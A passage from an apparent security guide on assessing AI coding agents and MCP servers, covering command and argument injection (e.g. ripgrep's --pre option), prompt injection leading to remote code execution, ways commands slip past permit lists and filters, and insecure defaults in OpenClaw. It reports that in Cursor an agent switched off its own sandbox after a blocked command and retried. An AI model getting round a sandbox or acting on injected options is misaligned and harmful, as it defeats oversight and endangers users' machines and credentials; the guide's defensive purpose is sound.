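The assessor records that a stranger who files an issue report may be able to run commands under the developer's account, which can read the company's cloud key.

To fix this, `run_search` should run `grep` without a shell, using the argument list `["grep", "-rn", text, "/home/dev/project"]`. The search text then no longer reaches a shell, but a term that starts with a hyphen could still change how `grep` behaves.

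### Scanning 39,884 repositories

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, May 2026) automated this kind of trace and then checked whether a working agent could trigger the flaws it found. It covers command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address that it shouldn't.

The VIPER-MCP system starts with static analysis, examining code without running it. Its first pass uses CodeQL to look for paths from a tool's arguments to a list of sinks. For command injection, the list has 14 functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 57 for Python. The system reports a path only if it finds no recognised sanitizer along that path.

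Such a report gives a file and line number, but an agent can only call a tool by name, and a server may offer many tools. A second pass therefore finds the smallest function enclosing the start of each path, identifies which tool that function belongs to, and checks the path again.

VIPER-MCP then runs the server and connects it to a live agent. One language model writes a request in ordinary language that should lead the agent to call the suspect tool with a test value. Monitoring code inside the server records what reaches the sink. Another model gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for whether the agent chose the right tool and one for how far the value got. The system rewords the request if the agent chose the wrong tool, and adjusts the value if the tool was right but the value didn't arrive intact.

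Sun and colleagues collected 47,647 public repositories and kept the 39,884 that held MCP servers in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. In these they confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They counted a vulnerability only if the agent called the intended tool, the test value reached the sink, and the operation had an observable effect. By publication, 67 of the vulnerabilities had identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. About half of the CVEs listed in the paper are for command injection. In a random sample of 500 servers, scanning took an average of about 15 minutes per server.

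The paper's main example is Bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a computer desktop. One of its 16 tools writes files. It takes a destination path and the file's contents, and it pasted the path into shell commands without checking or escaping it. The tool ran those commands with `sudo`, which gives full administrator rights, so anyone who could influence the path could run commands as the administrator. Bytebot runs in a container, a type of sandbox, so those rights did not automatically extend to the host machine. NIST's *CVE-2026-30631 Detail* (2026), the public record of the flaw, dates from July 21. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, according to *CVE-2026-30631* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

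The description of a file-writing tool doesn't show whether it uses a shell. In the maintenance agent's inventory, the entry for the file-writing server lists nine libraries and no shell. Given the Bytebot case, the assessor has good reason to search the server's code to confirm that it doesn't use one.

### How accurate the scanner is

Sun and colleagues compared VIPER-MCP with two other scanners on 260 servers, half of which had known vulnerabilities. Two security experts had examined the other half and found no exploitable flaws of the relevant kinds. One of the other scanners, MCPSafetyScanner, sends test requests to a running server without looking at its code. The other, Cisco's MCP Scanner, has a language model judge a server from its tool descriptions and settings.

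| Scanner | Vulnerable servers found (of 130) | Missed | False alarms on benign servers (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 | 10 (7.7%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 | 83 (63.8%) | 56 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 | 95 (73.1%) | 32 (24.6%) |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because it had itself found 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The other 63 came from public vulnerability records. Sun and colleagues attribute all ten of its misses to types of flaw that it doesn't look for, such as database command injection, so the misses are presumably all among those 63. If so, VIPER-MCP missed about 16% of the flaws that other people had found. That is still far better than the other two scanners did on the full set, and it is a fairer guide to how much to trust a clean result.

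Cisco's scanner flagged some tools because they were powerful. The study counted these flags as false alarms if the tools' code was sound, though an operator might have wanted to know about them.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Sun and colleagues removed them one at a time. The full version of VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in 120 of the vulnerable servers. Without the second static pass, it triggered flaws in 85. The number was 77 when it chose which earlier attempt to build on at random instead of by score, and 86 when it used a single revision method for both wrong tools and failed values. The first result suggests that people who test by hand should establish exactly which tool contains a suspected flaw before asking an agent to trigger it.

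In VIPER-MCP, Sun and colleagues don't count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run commands, since a caller who runs a command with it is using it as intended. MITRE's entry helps explain the distinction by describing two types of command injection. In the first, the programmer chooses the program and means the input to be only an argument, as in the line-counting tool. In the second, the input selects the whole command, and the programmer didn't expect an outsider to be able to supply it.

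A tool that openly runs commands resembles the second type once somebody connects it to an agent that reads strangers' text. Excluding such tools makes sense in a study of coding errors, but a clean scan does not show that they are safe. Assessors should identify the command-running tools in the inventory before they read any scan results. The distinction is also not perfectly sharp, as the paper's list of CVEs includes a server called command-executor-mcp-server.

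### When the model changes the argument

Sun and colleagues found that agents can change the values they receive before passing them to a tool. One server had a tool that expected a web address containing a project number. When the test request put a file path in place of the number, the agent replaced it with a number. In another server, context-sync, a Git tool pasted a file path between quotation marks in a shell command. The agent kept changing the test value, either by escaping its quotation marks and semicolons or by substituting a normal file name. The value reached the shell intact only after several rounds of revision.

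The model tidies up a file path full of punctuation because the path looks like a typing mistake. It isn't checking for security, or at least not consistently. The tidying still stops some attacks. If a stranger puts an odd value in a single issue report, the maintenance agent may well clean it before calling the search tool.

Shi and colleagues measured how much difference a model's caution can make by giving GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 792 hostile requests they wrote based on real vulnerabilities. With no defence, 56.6% of the attempts succeeded. When the model had to reconsider each tool call before sending it, the figure fell to 2.19%. Adding a specific warning to each tool's description reduced it to 0.04%. A warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a general one, which suggests that the warnings mostly made the model more wary and did little to help it understand the flaw.

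They present this as an alternative to repairing code. It works on a server whose code the operator can't see or change, and it covers several kinds of flaw with one method. It is well worth having as a temporary measure.

Having the model reconsider its calls doesn't replace the repair, though. Even with that step, 25 of the 792 hostile requests (3.16%) succeeded at least once. Comparing this with the 2.19% of individual attempts that succeeded suggests that those 25 requests worked about seven times in ten on average. An attacker who finds one of them can keep retrying it, because anyone can file another issue report and each report starts the maintenance agent afresh.

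A model also can't safely alter every strange value. A programmer who asks the agent to search for a line of code full of quotation marks needs it to search for exactly that line. A model that gets better at carrying out such requests exactly also gets better at delivering a hostile value intact. In one test by Ananto and colleagues, a model refused a request and then sent the tool exactly the arguments the attacker had written. Anyone who can reach the server directly also avoids any changes the model would make to values.

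A better model may not solve this. Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP with five different models as the agent. When GPT-5.4-mini planned the attempts, the system triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, whichever model the agent used. Changing the planning model mattered much more. When Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the attempts, it mostly refused to write the test requests, and the system triggered flaws in at most two servers. None of the five agent models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so an agent using one of those might resist more often. But the attacker chooses the planning model, and can choose one that doesn't refuse.

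The tidying can also mislead testers. Suppose the assessor asks the maintenance agent, in its chat window, to search for a placeholder value that contains a quotation mark. The model escapes the quotation mark, and the search tool returns "no matches". The assessor then records that the tool handled the value safely, although the tool never received the original value.

To avoid this, the assessor should first call the tool directly, using a small test program that sends the exact value to the MCP server. The test should run in a sandbox, under an account with no real credentials. If the placeholder word appears in the output as the result of a second command, the flaw exists, regardless of what the agent would have done. The assessor can then repeat the test through the agent, logging both the argument in the request and the one the server receives. If the two differ, the test shows how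 that model behaved on that occasion, which helps estimate how likely an attack is to succeed but is not evidence that the tool is safe.

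## Checking the options of permitted commands

Removing the shell from the code search tool stops a stranger's search term from becoming a second command. But the term still goes to a search program, which accepts options. These are values, like the `-l` in the line-counting tool, that change how a program runs and usually start with a hyphen. Some other ordinary programs have options that can write to a file or start another program. In argument injection, an outsider's text ends up where a program looks for options, so a command the operator permitted can do something the operator never considered.

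Programmers easily overlook argument injection. According to MITRE's *CWE-88*, the catalogue entry for this flaw, they may assume that a program will process only the options they wrote, especially once they have blocked separate commands. GCVE's *CWE-88*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, links 762 records to that entry, although at least one is a withdrawn duplicate.

### A search term read as an option

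Suppose that while repairing the code search tool, the developer also replaces `grep` with ripgrep, a faster search program whose command is `rg`.

```python
def run_search(text):
    command = ["rg", "-n", text, "/home/dev/project"]
    result = subprocess.run(command, capture_output=True, text=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The `-n` option adds line numbers. The developer had to drop `grep`'s `-r` option, which searches subfolders, because ripgrep does that by default and its own `-r` replaces the matching text in the printed results.

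The project is a command-line program with a `--files` option. A user reports in good faith that `--files` doesn't work, and the agent searches the code for that text. Python starts ripgrep with the arguments `-n`, `--files` and `/home/dev/project`.

Ripgrep has an option called `--files` too. According to Arch Linux's *RG(1)*, a copy of the ripgrep manual, it prints the name of each file that ripgrep would search, without searching any of them. The tool therefore returns a list of the project's files, which the agent may mistake for a list of files that mention the broken option.

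Nobody attacked anything here, and the search term contains no shell special characters. Python passed each value to ripgrep separately and intact. But the list has no record of who wrote each value, so ripgrep treats both the developer's `-n` and the model's `--files` as options.

The mistake in this example only produces a wrong answer. Ripgrep also has an option, `--pre`, that runs a named program on every file and searches the output, so that people can search formats such as PDF. An outsider who could supply that option could choose which program runs under the developer's account.

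A check for suspicious characters often misses this flaw because hyphens are normal in names. In MITRE's example, a program lists a file's details and accepts only names made of letters, digits, underscores and hyphens. This rule blocks shell characters but allows the name `-aR`, which makes the program list a whole tree of folders.

### The argument separator

The usual fix is to put the argument separator `--` before the outside value. A program that supports it treats every argument after it as an ordinary value, not an option, even one that starts with a hyphen.

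```python
command = ["rg", "-n", "--", text, "/home/dev/project"]
```

Ripgrep now searches for the text `--files`. Its manual describes an alternative, `-e`, which treats the next value as the search text even if it starts with a hyphen.

POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, recommends the separator convention (The Open Group, 2013), but standard programs that claim to conform to its guidelines must follow them completely. Most standard programs do, and The Open Group's accompanying notes treat the rest as exceptions. Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options* names two of these, `echo` and `test`. POSIX doesn't cover ripgrep and thousands of other programs, whose authors choose whether to support the separator, so the reviewer has to read each manual and then try the separator.

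Even in a program that honours the `--` separator, it applies only to the values after it. If a tool also lets the model choose a folder and puts the folder name before the `--`, the program can still treat that name as an option. The separator also fails directly after an option that expects a value, because the program takes the two hyphens as that value.

A file path after the separator can still lead outside the project, and many programs treat a single hyphen there as standard input. The path check in the line-counting tool deals with both problems.

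Options can also come from outside the command. If the environment variable `RIPGREP_CONFIG_PATH` names a settings file, ripgrep behaves as if the options in that file came first on the command line. The separator comes later, so it doesn't affect them. Adding `--no-config` before the separator makes ripgrep ignore the file.

### Permitting commands by name

The code search tool runs a single program. Many coding agents instead have a general command tool that lets the model write any command, and the host application decides which commands need the user's approval. In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (October 2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes how it used argument injection to make three popular agents run code of its choosing without that approval. (RCE stands for remote code execution.) The company typed the instructions itself, but reports that they also work when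 hidden in places such as code comments. It compares three designs for controlling commands: a list of permitted names, a dedicated wrapper for each command, and a sandbox.

The host application checks the first word of the command against a list of permitted names. If `grep` is on the list, a `grep` command runs, and if not, the user has to approve it. Such a list takes minutes to write and spares the user many prompts, but it permits every option of every listed program.

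OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had this flaw. According to *CVE-2025-54558* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions before 0.9.0 automatically approved ripgrep, even with the options that start other programs. Those programs can modify the user's files. Someone could easily consider ripgrep safe, because its manual correctly states that none of its own options modify those files.

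A more careful list also covers the options that follow a command's name. Salesforce's coding agent, Agentforce Vibes, allows two kinds of entry. An exact entry for `git status` approves only that command, so the user must still approve `git status --short`. A flexible entry approves the command with any arguments. The exact entry is safer but produces more prompts, and people may stop reading them. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) cites a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of approval requests. Many of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't show how often people approve something harmful.

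A third possibility is to allow a program but filter out its dangerous options. One of the agents that Trail of Bits attacked already filtered the best-known dangerous options, but other permitted programs had options that nobody had filtered. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments "are fragile". Claude Code does check some programs individually. For instance, a general rule allowing `find`, which looks for files, won't automatically approve a `find` command that deletes files or runs other programs. Anthropic had to work out which options of `find` do this, and would have to do the same for every other program.

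Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 of them from public projects that use coding agents. They had a language model propose other commands with the same effect as the forbidden ones, and ran each proposal in a sandbox to confirm it. Across seven kinds of operation, such as reading or deleting a file, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that tried to block an operation missed at least one command that performs it. Blocking every command they found that can read a file would take 217 more entries on average. The true number could be higher, since the model may have missed some commands.

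Most of these lists came from little-known projects. The 11 from the most popular projects had the lowest failure rates for four of the seven operations, but 11 lists are too few for a firm conclusion. Some authors may have wanted only to stop the agent from deleting something by mistake. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe rules of this kind as "guardrails against accidents", and the rules are useful for that purpose.

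### Checking exactly what will run

SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* describes a June 2026 report by Adversa AI, another security company, which tested eleven popular open-source agents. The company found that in ten of them, the command that the shell ran could differ from the text that the safeguard inspected.

A check is sound only if it examines exactly what will be executed. A shell interprets a command line before running it, so a filter that reads the line beforehand checks something different from the final command. Adding more patterns to the filter doesn't remove that difference.

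The check should therefore come after the command is interpreted, or the command should not be interpreted at all. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for Codex's command rules, says that Codex compares a rule with the list of separate arguments, in the form that the operating system receives. If the model writes a simple chain of shell commands, Codex splits it and checks each one. If the script uses more advanced shell features, Codex treats the whole script as a single command, so a rule that permits one of the commands inside it won't match. Claude Code similarly asks the user when it can't fully parse a command. Both designs cause some unnecessary prompts, which is a reasonable tradeoff.

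Even a complete list of arguments may not include everything that affects a command. Ripgrep's settings file adds options that are not in the list, and Git can run hooks, which are scripts stored with a project, whatever options the command contains. Claude Code therefore asks before changing to a different folder and running Git there.

### Wrappers

A wrapper is a function that runs one particular program for the agent. The model supplies only a few values, such as a search term, and the wrapper checks them and builds the command. The code search tool is a wrapper, and so are many of the tools that MCP servers offer. Trail of Bits calls this design the facade pattern and considers it significantly better than a list of permitted command names but less safe than a sandbox.

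A wrapper's advantage is that the programmer chooses the options, so the model can't add one unless the wrapper lets a value act as an option, as the code search tool did before the developer added the separator. One of the three agents that Trail of Bits attacked had this flaw in its file-finding wrapper. Trail of Bits advises programmers always to put `--` before the outside value and never to start a shell.

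Wrappers can also pass on options that they should block. A 2026 advisory for GitPython, a library that lets Python programs run Git, describes functions that forwarded options to a Git command without checking them, which could let an attacker overwrite files. The GCVE listing shows this advisory as withdrawn because it duplicated another one. A tool can therefore inherit the flaw from a library even if the tool's author wrote careful code.

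A wrapper takes more work than an entry in a list of permitted commands. Developers have to write and test one for each program, and extend it whenever the agent needs another feature. An agent that only searches code needs very few wrappers, but a general coding agent may use dozens of programs in ways that nobody can predict, so its developers tend to prefer lists.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can do instead of checking the command itself. The operating system refuses any action outside the limits, whichever option caused it, so a reviewer's mistake about ripgrep's options does less damage. According to University of Vermont guidance, Claude Code evaluates its permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the command and every program it starts.

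An injected option still works within the sandbox's limits, so a command that is allowed to write to the project folder can damage the project. The sandbox may also cover only some of the agent's tools. According to the same guidance, Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to the agent's built-in file reader. An operator also shouldn't assume that a sandbox for commands restricts the maintenance agent's MCP servers.

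Trail of Bits acknowledges that setting up a sandbox takes care, because it must allow legitimate tasks while stopping harmful ones. A sandbox can also block useful work. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex's default sandbox mode keeps network access off unless the user enables it, so a command that downloads a library will fail until then.

People usually deal with such failures by making exceptions. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. This keeps engineers working, but it makes the list of permitted commands more important, because those commands run without the sandbox's protection. Codex's rules match the beginning of a command, so a rule that permits a program by name also permits whatever options follow. Anyone who uses such rules to exempt commands from a sandbox should check those commands' options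 first.

### A procedure for the reviewer

1. List every command that the agent can cause to run without approval. Start with the host application's permission files, including the approvals that users have saved over time. Claude Code and Codex both write a new rule to a file when a user chooses to stop being asked about a command. Add the commands that the host application permits by default, and the programs that each tool starts in its own code.

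2. Read the manual for the installed version of each program. Look for options that write or delete files, start other programs or load further settings, and note any settings file or environment variable that can add options. Some programs, such as test runners, execute the project's code as their normal job. Checking their options won't make them safe.

3. For each outside value, find out who can influence it and where it goes in the command.

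4. Remove the command, fix it or isolate it. Removing it can mean deleting it from the list of permitted commands or, as MITRE suggests, replacing it with a function built into the programming language. Fixing it usually means a wrapper with a separator. Isolate a command in a sandbox if its purpose is to run code, or if it has too many dangerous options to control.

5. Test the result with an option that only prints something, such as `--version`. Send it as the outside value, directly to the tool, so that the model can't change it on the way.

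### Applying it to the code search tool

The code search tool runs one program, ripgrep, without approval whenever the agent calls the tool. Strangers can influence the search term. Neither the developer nor the model's instructions affect how ripgrep reads the term, even though they might seem to restrict what the agent searches for.

The ripgrep manual describes more than a hundred options, and only a few of them matter here.

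| Option or setting | What it does | Does the tool need it? |
|---|---|---|
| `--pre` | Runs a chosen program on each file and searches the output | No |
| `--hostname-bin` | Runs a chosen program to find the computer's name | No |
| `-z` | Starts decompression programs, such as `gzip`, to search compressed files | No |
| `--follow` | Follows links, which may lead outside the project | No |
| `--files` | Lists file names instead of searching | No |
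| `RIPGREP_CONFIG_PATH` | Names a settings file that can add any of these options | No |

The developer could write a filter that rejects the five options, but the filter would need updating whenever ripgrep added another. The separator blocks all of them in the search term, including future ones, and `--no-config` deals with the settings file:

```python
command = ["rg", "--no-config", "-n", "--", text, "/home/dev/project"]
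```

The assessor then calls the tool directly with the search term `--version`. Before the repair, ripgrep would have printed its version number. Now the tool should return the project lines that contain `--version`, or nothing if there aren't any. The assessor also adds ripgrep's version to the inventory, which so far lists only the version of the server that starts it. An update to ripgrep could change its options without any change to the server.

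## Checking the settings a tool ships with

The developer has repaired the code search tool, but the file-writing server needs a different kind of check. It runs with its default settings and listens on a network port, and nobody has tested whether other machines can connect to it. Reading the server's code may not show whether they can, because the same code can be safe or unsafe depending on one line in a settings file that the developer has probably never opened.

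### Insecure defaults, code flaws and misconfigurations

An insecure default is a setting that is unsafe unless the user changes it. An assessor can find one by installing the tool on a clean machine, changing nothing, and checking what an outsider can do with it. A warning in the manual doesn't make the default safe, because many users won't read it.

An insecure default is a setting that is unsafe as shipped. The operator has to change it, and the supplier has to ship a safer one, or every new user will start with the same problem. A code flaw, by contrast, makes the program do something its author never intended, and the remedy is a corrected version. In a misconfiguration, someone made a tool unsafe after it shipped, so the operator can put the setting back.

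Real cases can be hard to classify as either a misconfiguration or a flaw in the code. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. (According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and dropped that name on January 27, 2026, so early sources use other names.) Its `allowInsecureAuth` setting was off by default. An operator who turned it on and also served OpenClaw's control page over an unencrypted connection could let someone in with full privileges and without the usual device approval. GitLab's *GHSA-3cvx-236h-m9fj* (2026) notes that this required an insecure choice by the operator, and scores the problem 4.9 out of 10. The case looks like a misconfiguration, but the setting also allowed more access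 than the developers had intended, and they changed the code.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse access unless someone has given permission. Their main argument was that this makes mistakes easier to notice. People complain when a designer forgets to grant a permission they need, but nobody notices when a designer forgets to forbid something, because everything still works. For example, a file-writing server works normally for its owner, who may not notice that the whole office can use it.

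The rule also covers what a program does when a setting is missing. OpenClaw's gateway, the central program that accepts connections from the apps controlling the agent, uses a token (a long password meant for programs) as its login. According to OpenClaw (2026), version 2026.1.30 fixed a bug that could turn a default token into the word "undefined", which an attacker could easily guess. Current versions refuse to start if the token is blank, is the word "undefined" or "null", or is a placeholder copied from a published example, according to the *Network exposure* page of OpenClaw's documentation.

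### Which network addresses it listens on

A program that accepts network connections listens on one or more addresses, and these determine who can connect.

| Address | Who can connect |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 (the loopback address, also called localhost) | Programs on the same machine |
| One network address, such as 192.168.1.20 | Machines that can reach that network |
| 0.0.0.0 (all interfaces) | Any machine that can reach any of the computer's addresses |

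Sources disagree about which of these OpenClaw used by default. *Known Vulnerabilities*, a page on ClawDocs, a site that doesn't appear to be official, blames an old default of 0.0.0.0 for the large number of OpenClaw installations that scanners found on the internet in early 2026. The project's own code suggests otherwise. OpenClaw's security audit, a command that checks a user's settings, already treated a missing address setting as "loopback" when *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly and Steinberger, 2026) edited it on January 26, 2026. So on an ordinary computer, the default was local before the scans that ClawDocs lists, the earliest of which dates from January 31.

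This evidence is indirect because the line is part of the audit, not the code that opens the port. It also doesn't show what the first versions did in November 2025. But later documentation gives loopback as the default too. ClawDocs tells readers to change `gateway.host`, which is missing from the project's sample configuration. The real setting is `gateway.bind`, so a reader who followed the site's instructions might stay exposed.

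Containers are the exception, and the default for them has changed. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 means the container itself, so a gateway that listens only there can't receive connections from the computer running the container. An earlier revision of the manual, OpenClaw's *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat*, warned that the loopback default left the gateway unreachable in Docker, the best-known container software. By May 2026, according to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), the default depended on whether the program detected a container. Current versions listen on all interfaces when they detect one, and OpenClaw's *Security* lists container images as a deliberate exception to the project's "conservative defaults".

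Even the current documentation isn't consistent. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* still has a warning that the gateway is unreachable in Docker by default, which probably predates the change. According to OpenClaw's *Networking and storage*, the Docker setup script automatically sets the wider option so that a browser on the host computer can reach the gateway. In one OpenClaw revision, the start script for Podman, an alternative to Docker, used loopback. An assessor therefore needs to know the version, installation method and script to determine the default setting.

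ClawDocs lists 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations on January 31 and 42,665 on February 9, although OpenClaw listened only locally by default on ordinary computers. Presumably some operators had chosen a wider setting, and others ran OpenClaw in containers or put another program in front of it. These cases look the same in a scan from outside.

A container that listens on all interfaces is exposed to the internet only if the operator publishes its port. Docker then makes that port available on all the host's addresses unless the operator names one. Docker's forwarding rules may let this traffic past a firewall that seems to block the port, so the OpenClaw documentation advises scanning the machine from outside. The assessor should do the same for any tool in a container.

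### How a reverse proxy makes strangers look local

Operators often put a reverse proxy in front of a program that listens only locally, to receive outside requests and pass them on. O'Reilly and Steinberger's change addressed a serious weakness in how OpenClaw handled this setup.

1. The operator leaves the gateway on 127.0.0.1 and installs a proxy on the same machine.
2. A stranger sends a request to the proxy over the internet.
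3. The proxy opens its own connection to the gateway. Because the proxy runs on the same machine, that connection comes from 127.0.0.1.
4. The gateway looks at the address, concludes that the request is local, and gives it the trust it would give the owner.

Step four could let the stranger skip the login and get a new device approved automatically. Nobody had changed the gateway's address setting, and an assessor who checked only that setting would have found it safe.

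Proxies normally add a header, a line of extra information that gives the original sender's address. After the change, the gateway treats a request with such a header as outside traffic unless the operator has listed the proxy as trusted. If the login is off, the gateway refuses the request. The operator has to list the proxies because a stranger can write a header too.

The same assumption appeared elsewhere in the program. A component that receives messages from BlueBubbles, a service for iMessage, accepted any request from 127.0.0.1 without checking the password, so strangers could send the agent messages through a proxy. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) rates this flaw 7.5 and lists 2026.2.12 as the first fixed version. GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026) describes a later problem, in which the gateway could accept a forged local address in the headers even when the operator had listed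 the trusted proxies.

These are code flaws, since the developers never meant to trust strangers. Still, a tool that lets local callers skip its login is unsafe behind a proxy unless it can reliably tell which callers are local. An assessor who finds such an exemption should send a request through the proxy, from another machine and without a password, and check that the tool refuses it.

### Whether it asks for a login, and what the login allows

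Before version 2026.1.29, released on January 30, 2026, OpenClaw's setup let operators run it without a login. That version removed the option and made the gateway refuse connections unless the operator had set a token or password, with an exception for Tailscale, a private networking service that identifies its users. The release notes list this as a breaking change, meaning that some existing installations would stop working until their owners acted.

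The option to run without a login has since returned, but only for operators who set it explicitly on a trusted machine, and the setup prompts don't offer it. Setup now creates a token even for a local-only gateway. A token is useful there because other programs on the machine, and sometimes web pages, can reach a local port. ClawDocs describes a flaw in earlier versions that let a malicious link steal the gateway's credentials through the victim's own browser, even if the gateway was local.

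What the login allows also matters. OpenClaw's shared token gives full operator access, even if the caller requests narrower permissions. The project advises against giving the token to people the operator doesn't trust, and recommends separate gateways for groups that shouldn't share access.

Agents that take orders by chat also need to authenticate senders, because anyone who can send a message can put text in front of the model. On most channels, OpenClaw answers an unknown sender with a pairing code and doesn't process the message. A few workplace channels trust every member of the workspace by default. That may suit a team of five, but the assessor then has to list every member's messages as an input.

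### The account, the files and the sharing

By default, most tools run under the account of whoever starts them, although this rarely appears in a settings file. The maintenance agent's four servers got access to the cloud key this way, without anyone deciding they should have it.

OpenClaw's control page includes a terminal that lets an administrator run commands on the machine that runs the gateway. The terminal starts with the gateway's environment variables, including any passwords stored there. It is on by default, although the sample configuration on the same documentation page turns it off, so an operator who leaves out that line gets a terminal. Because the shared token grants administrator rights, someone who steals it can probably run commands on the machine. OpenClaw does not open the terminal for agents that it fully sandboxes.

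An assessor should also find out what the tool stores and who can read it. OpenClaw stores the tokens for a user's connected accounts as plain text in a database in its configuration folder. The project tells users to treat the folder and its backups as credentials. If a backup service copied the folder to a shared drive, everyone with access to the drive could read the tokens.

Tools can share information that their users never meant to send. OpenClaw can announce itself on the local network so that phones and other devices find it. Until version 2026.1.29, these announcements could include the program's install path, which reveals the user's name on that computer, and whether the machine accepted remote logins. The announcements are now shorter by default, and they start automatically on Macs but are optional on other systems.

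Another sharing default matters more for an agent. An OpenClaw agent with the message tool can send messages across different conversations and chat services unless the operator restricts it. A stranger's message in one app could therefore lead the agent to send something to another. No login check would stop this, because the agent is already logged in to both.

### What the internet scans measured

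Several studies have counted AI tools that anyone on the internet can reach. This is slightly different from counting tools with insecure defaults, though people often cite the studies as evidence of those.

To find the 640 MCP servers mentioned earlier, Padilla gathered up to 4,110 possible addresses per run from eleven sources, including package registries, public records of website certificates and internet-wide scanners. A program sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the ones that answered correctly. Padilla then sent harmless test inputs to 414 of these servers, checked the most likely findings by hand, and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers through GitHub. Nineteen of those vulnerabilities were public when the paper appeared.

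Although 91.8% of the 414 servers had no OAuth, some of them used another kind of login. The figure also leaves out servers that demanded a login straight away, because they did not count as confirmed and were never tested. In the July 21 run, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) had tools that a caller could use without credentials. Padilla reports this count only for that run. It is a better estimate of how many servers were open, though it too leaves out those that refused the opening message.

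Padilla's results also list 380 servers with "authentication deficiencies", by far the most common finding. These are the same 380 servers that had no OAuth, so this is not additional evidence. The counts for other kinds of flaw, such as command injection in 38 servers, come from automated checks whose accuracy Padilla has not yet measured. The 68 reported vulnerabilities are more reliable because Padilla checked them personally, though alone.

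The security company Censys, which scans the entire public IPv4 internet, has a much larger count. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the number of servers with AI-related software open to the internet grew by 63%, from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026. In July, 113,926 of these servers ran n8n, a tool that connects apps and databases to AI models and stores the passwords for all of them. OpenClaw came second, with less than half as many.

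Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove a server is vulnerable or compromised. An n8n server with a strong password and the latest update would still be counted. Version numbers are better evidence of risk. Censys could read the version on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. An attacker might still need an account to exploit it. But a critical flaw is serious on a server that stores other systems' passwords, and the typical n8n server was about four months behind on updates.

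*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a smaller count by Mysterium VPN, which also sells security products. Mysterium found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. An application that shows its own login page might not count as having such a gate, so the share with no protection could be well below 98%.

None of these studies measured defaults directly. An exposed server may have shipped open, or its operator may have opened it on purpose. The scans also miss some insecure defaults. If the maintenance agent's file-writing server listens on all interfaces, Censys probably won't find it because the laptop sits behind an office or home router, but everyone on the same Wi-Fi network could still connect.

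### Relaxed rules in built-in browsers

Some defaults can't be changed in a tool's settings. Several AI coding assistants now include a browser, so that the agent can preview a project or read a web page. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, so it doesn't let a page run commands on the computer or choose what the address bar shows, and it doesn't let a local file read the user's other files. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes an October 2026 study in which researchers at Forever Security found that one of these rules failed in each of five products.

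| Product | What failed | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could get the agent to run a command, after the user pressed one key | Fixed it on October 1 without replying to the researchers |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could show a false address in the address bar | Fixed it on October 13, before the researchers had reported it |
| Codex | A local page could read any file on the disk | OpenAI had not replied to a July report; no fix by October 29 |
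| VS Code | The same | Microsoft declined the report; no fix by October 29 |
| Claude Desktop | The same | Anthropic declined this report but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later |

The file-reading problem had two causes. Codex didn't limit local pages to the project folder at all, an insecure default that users had no obvious way to notice. VS Code and Claude Desktop limited the page but not the background scripts it started, a code flaw that could be fixed by applying the same limit to everything the page starts. In all three tools, clicking a link to a file in a hostile project could expose login keys and cloud credentials.

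In Cursor, the sandbox blocked the command at first. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The researchers' test only opened the Calculator app, and the attack didn't work every time because it depended on the model. Still, a protective setting that the agent can change is only as reliable as the agent. An assessor should check both the value of each safe default and who or what can change it.

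Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because users see a prompt asking whether they trust the project folder. Their position is partly reasonable, because building or testing a project usually runs its code, so someone who trusts a folder has already accepted a good deal of risk. Forever's Gal Weizman replies that the prompt protects nobody, because everyone agrees to it in order to use the assistant.

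Weizman's argument is stronger, at least on defaults. If a product is of little use until people accept the unsafe option, that option is in practice the default. The prompt also doesn't tell users that opening one file may let that file read the whole disk, so people who trust a folder probably aren't agreeing to that. Until fixes arrive, Weizman advises teams with Codex or VS Code to list the projects they have trusted and check the HTML files in them.

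### Grok Build and the link that wasn't secret

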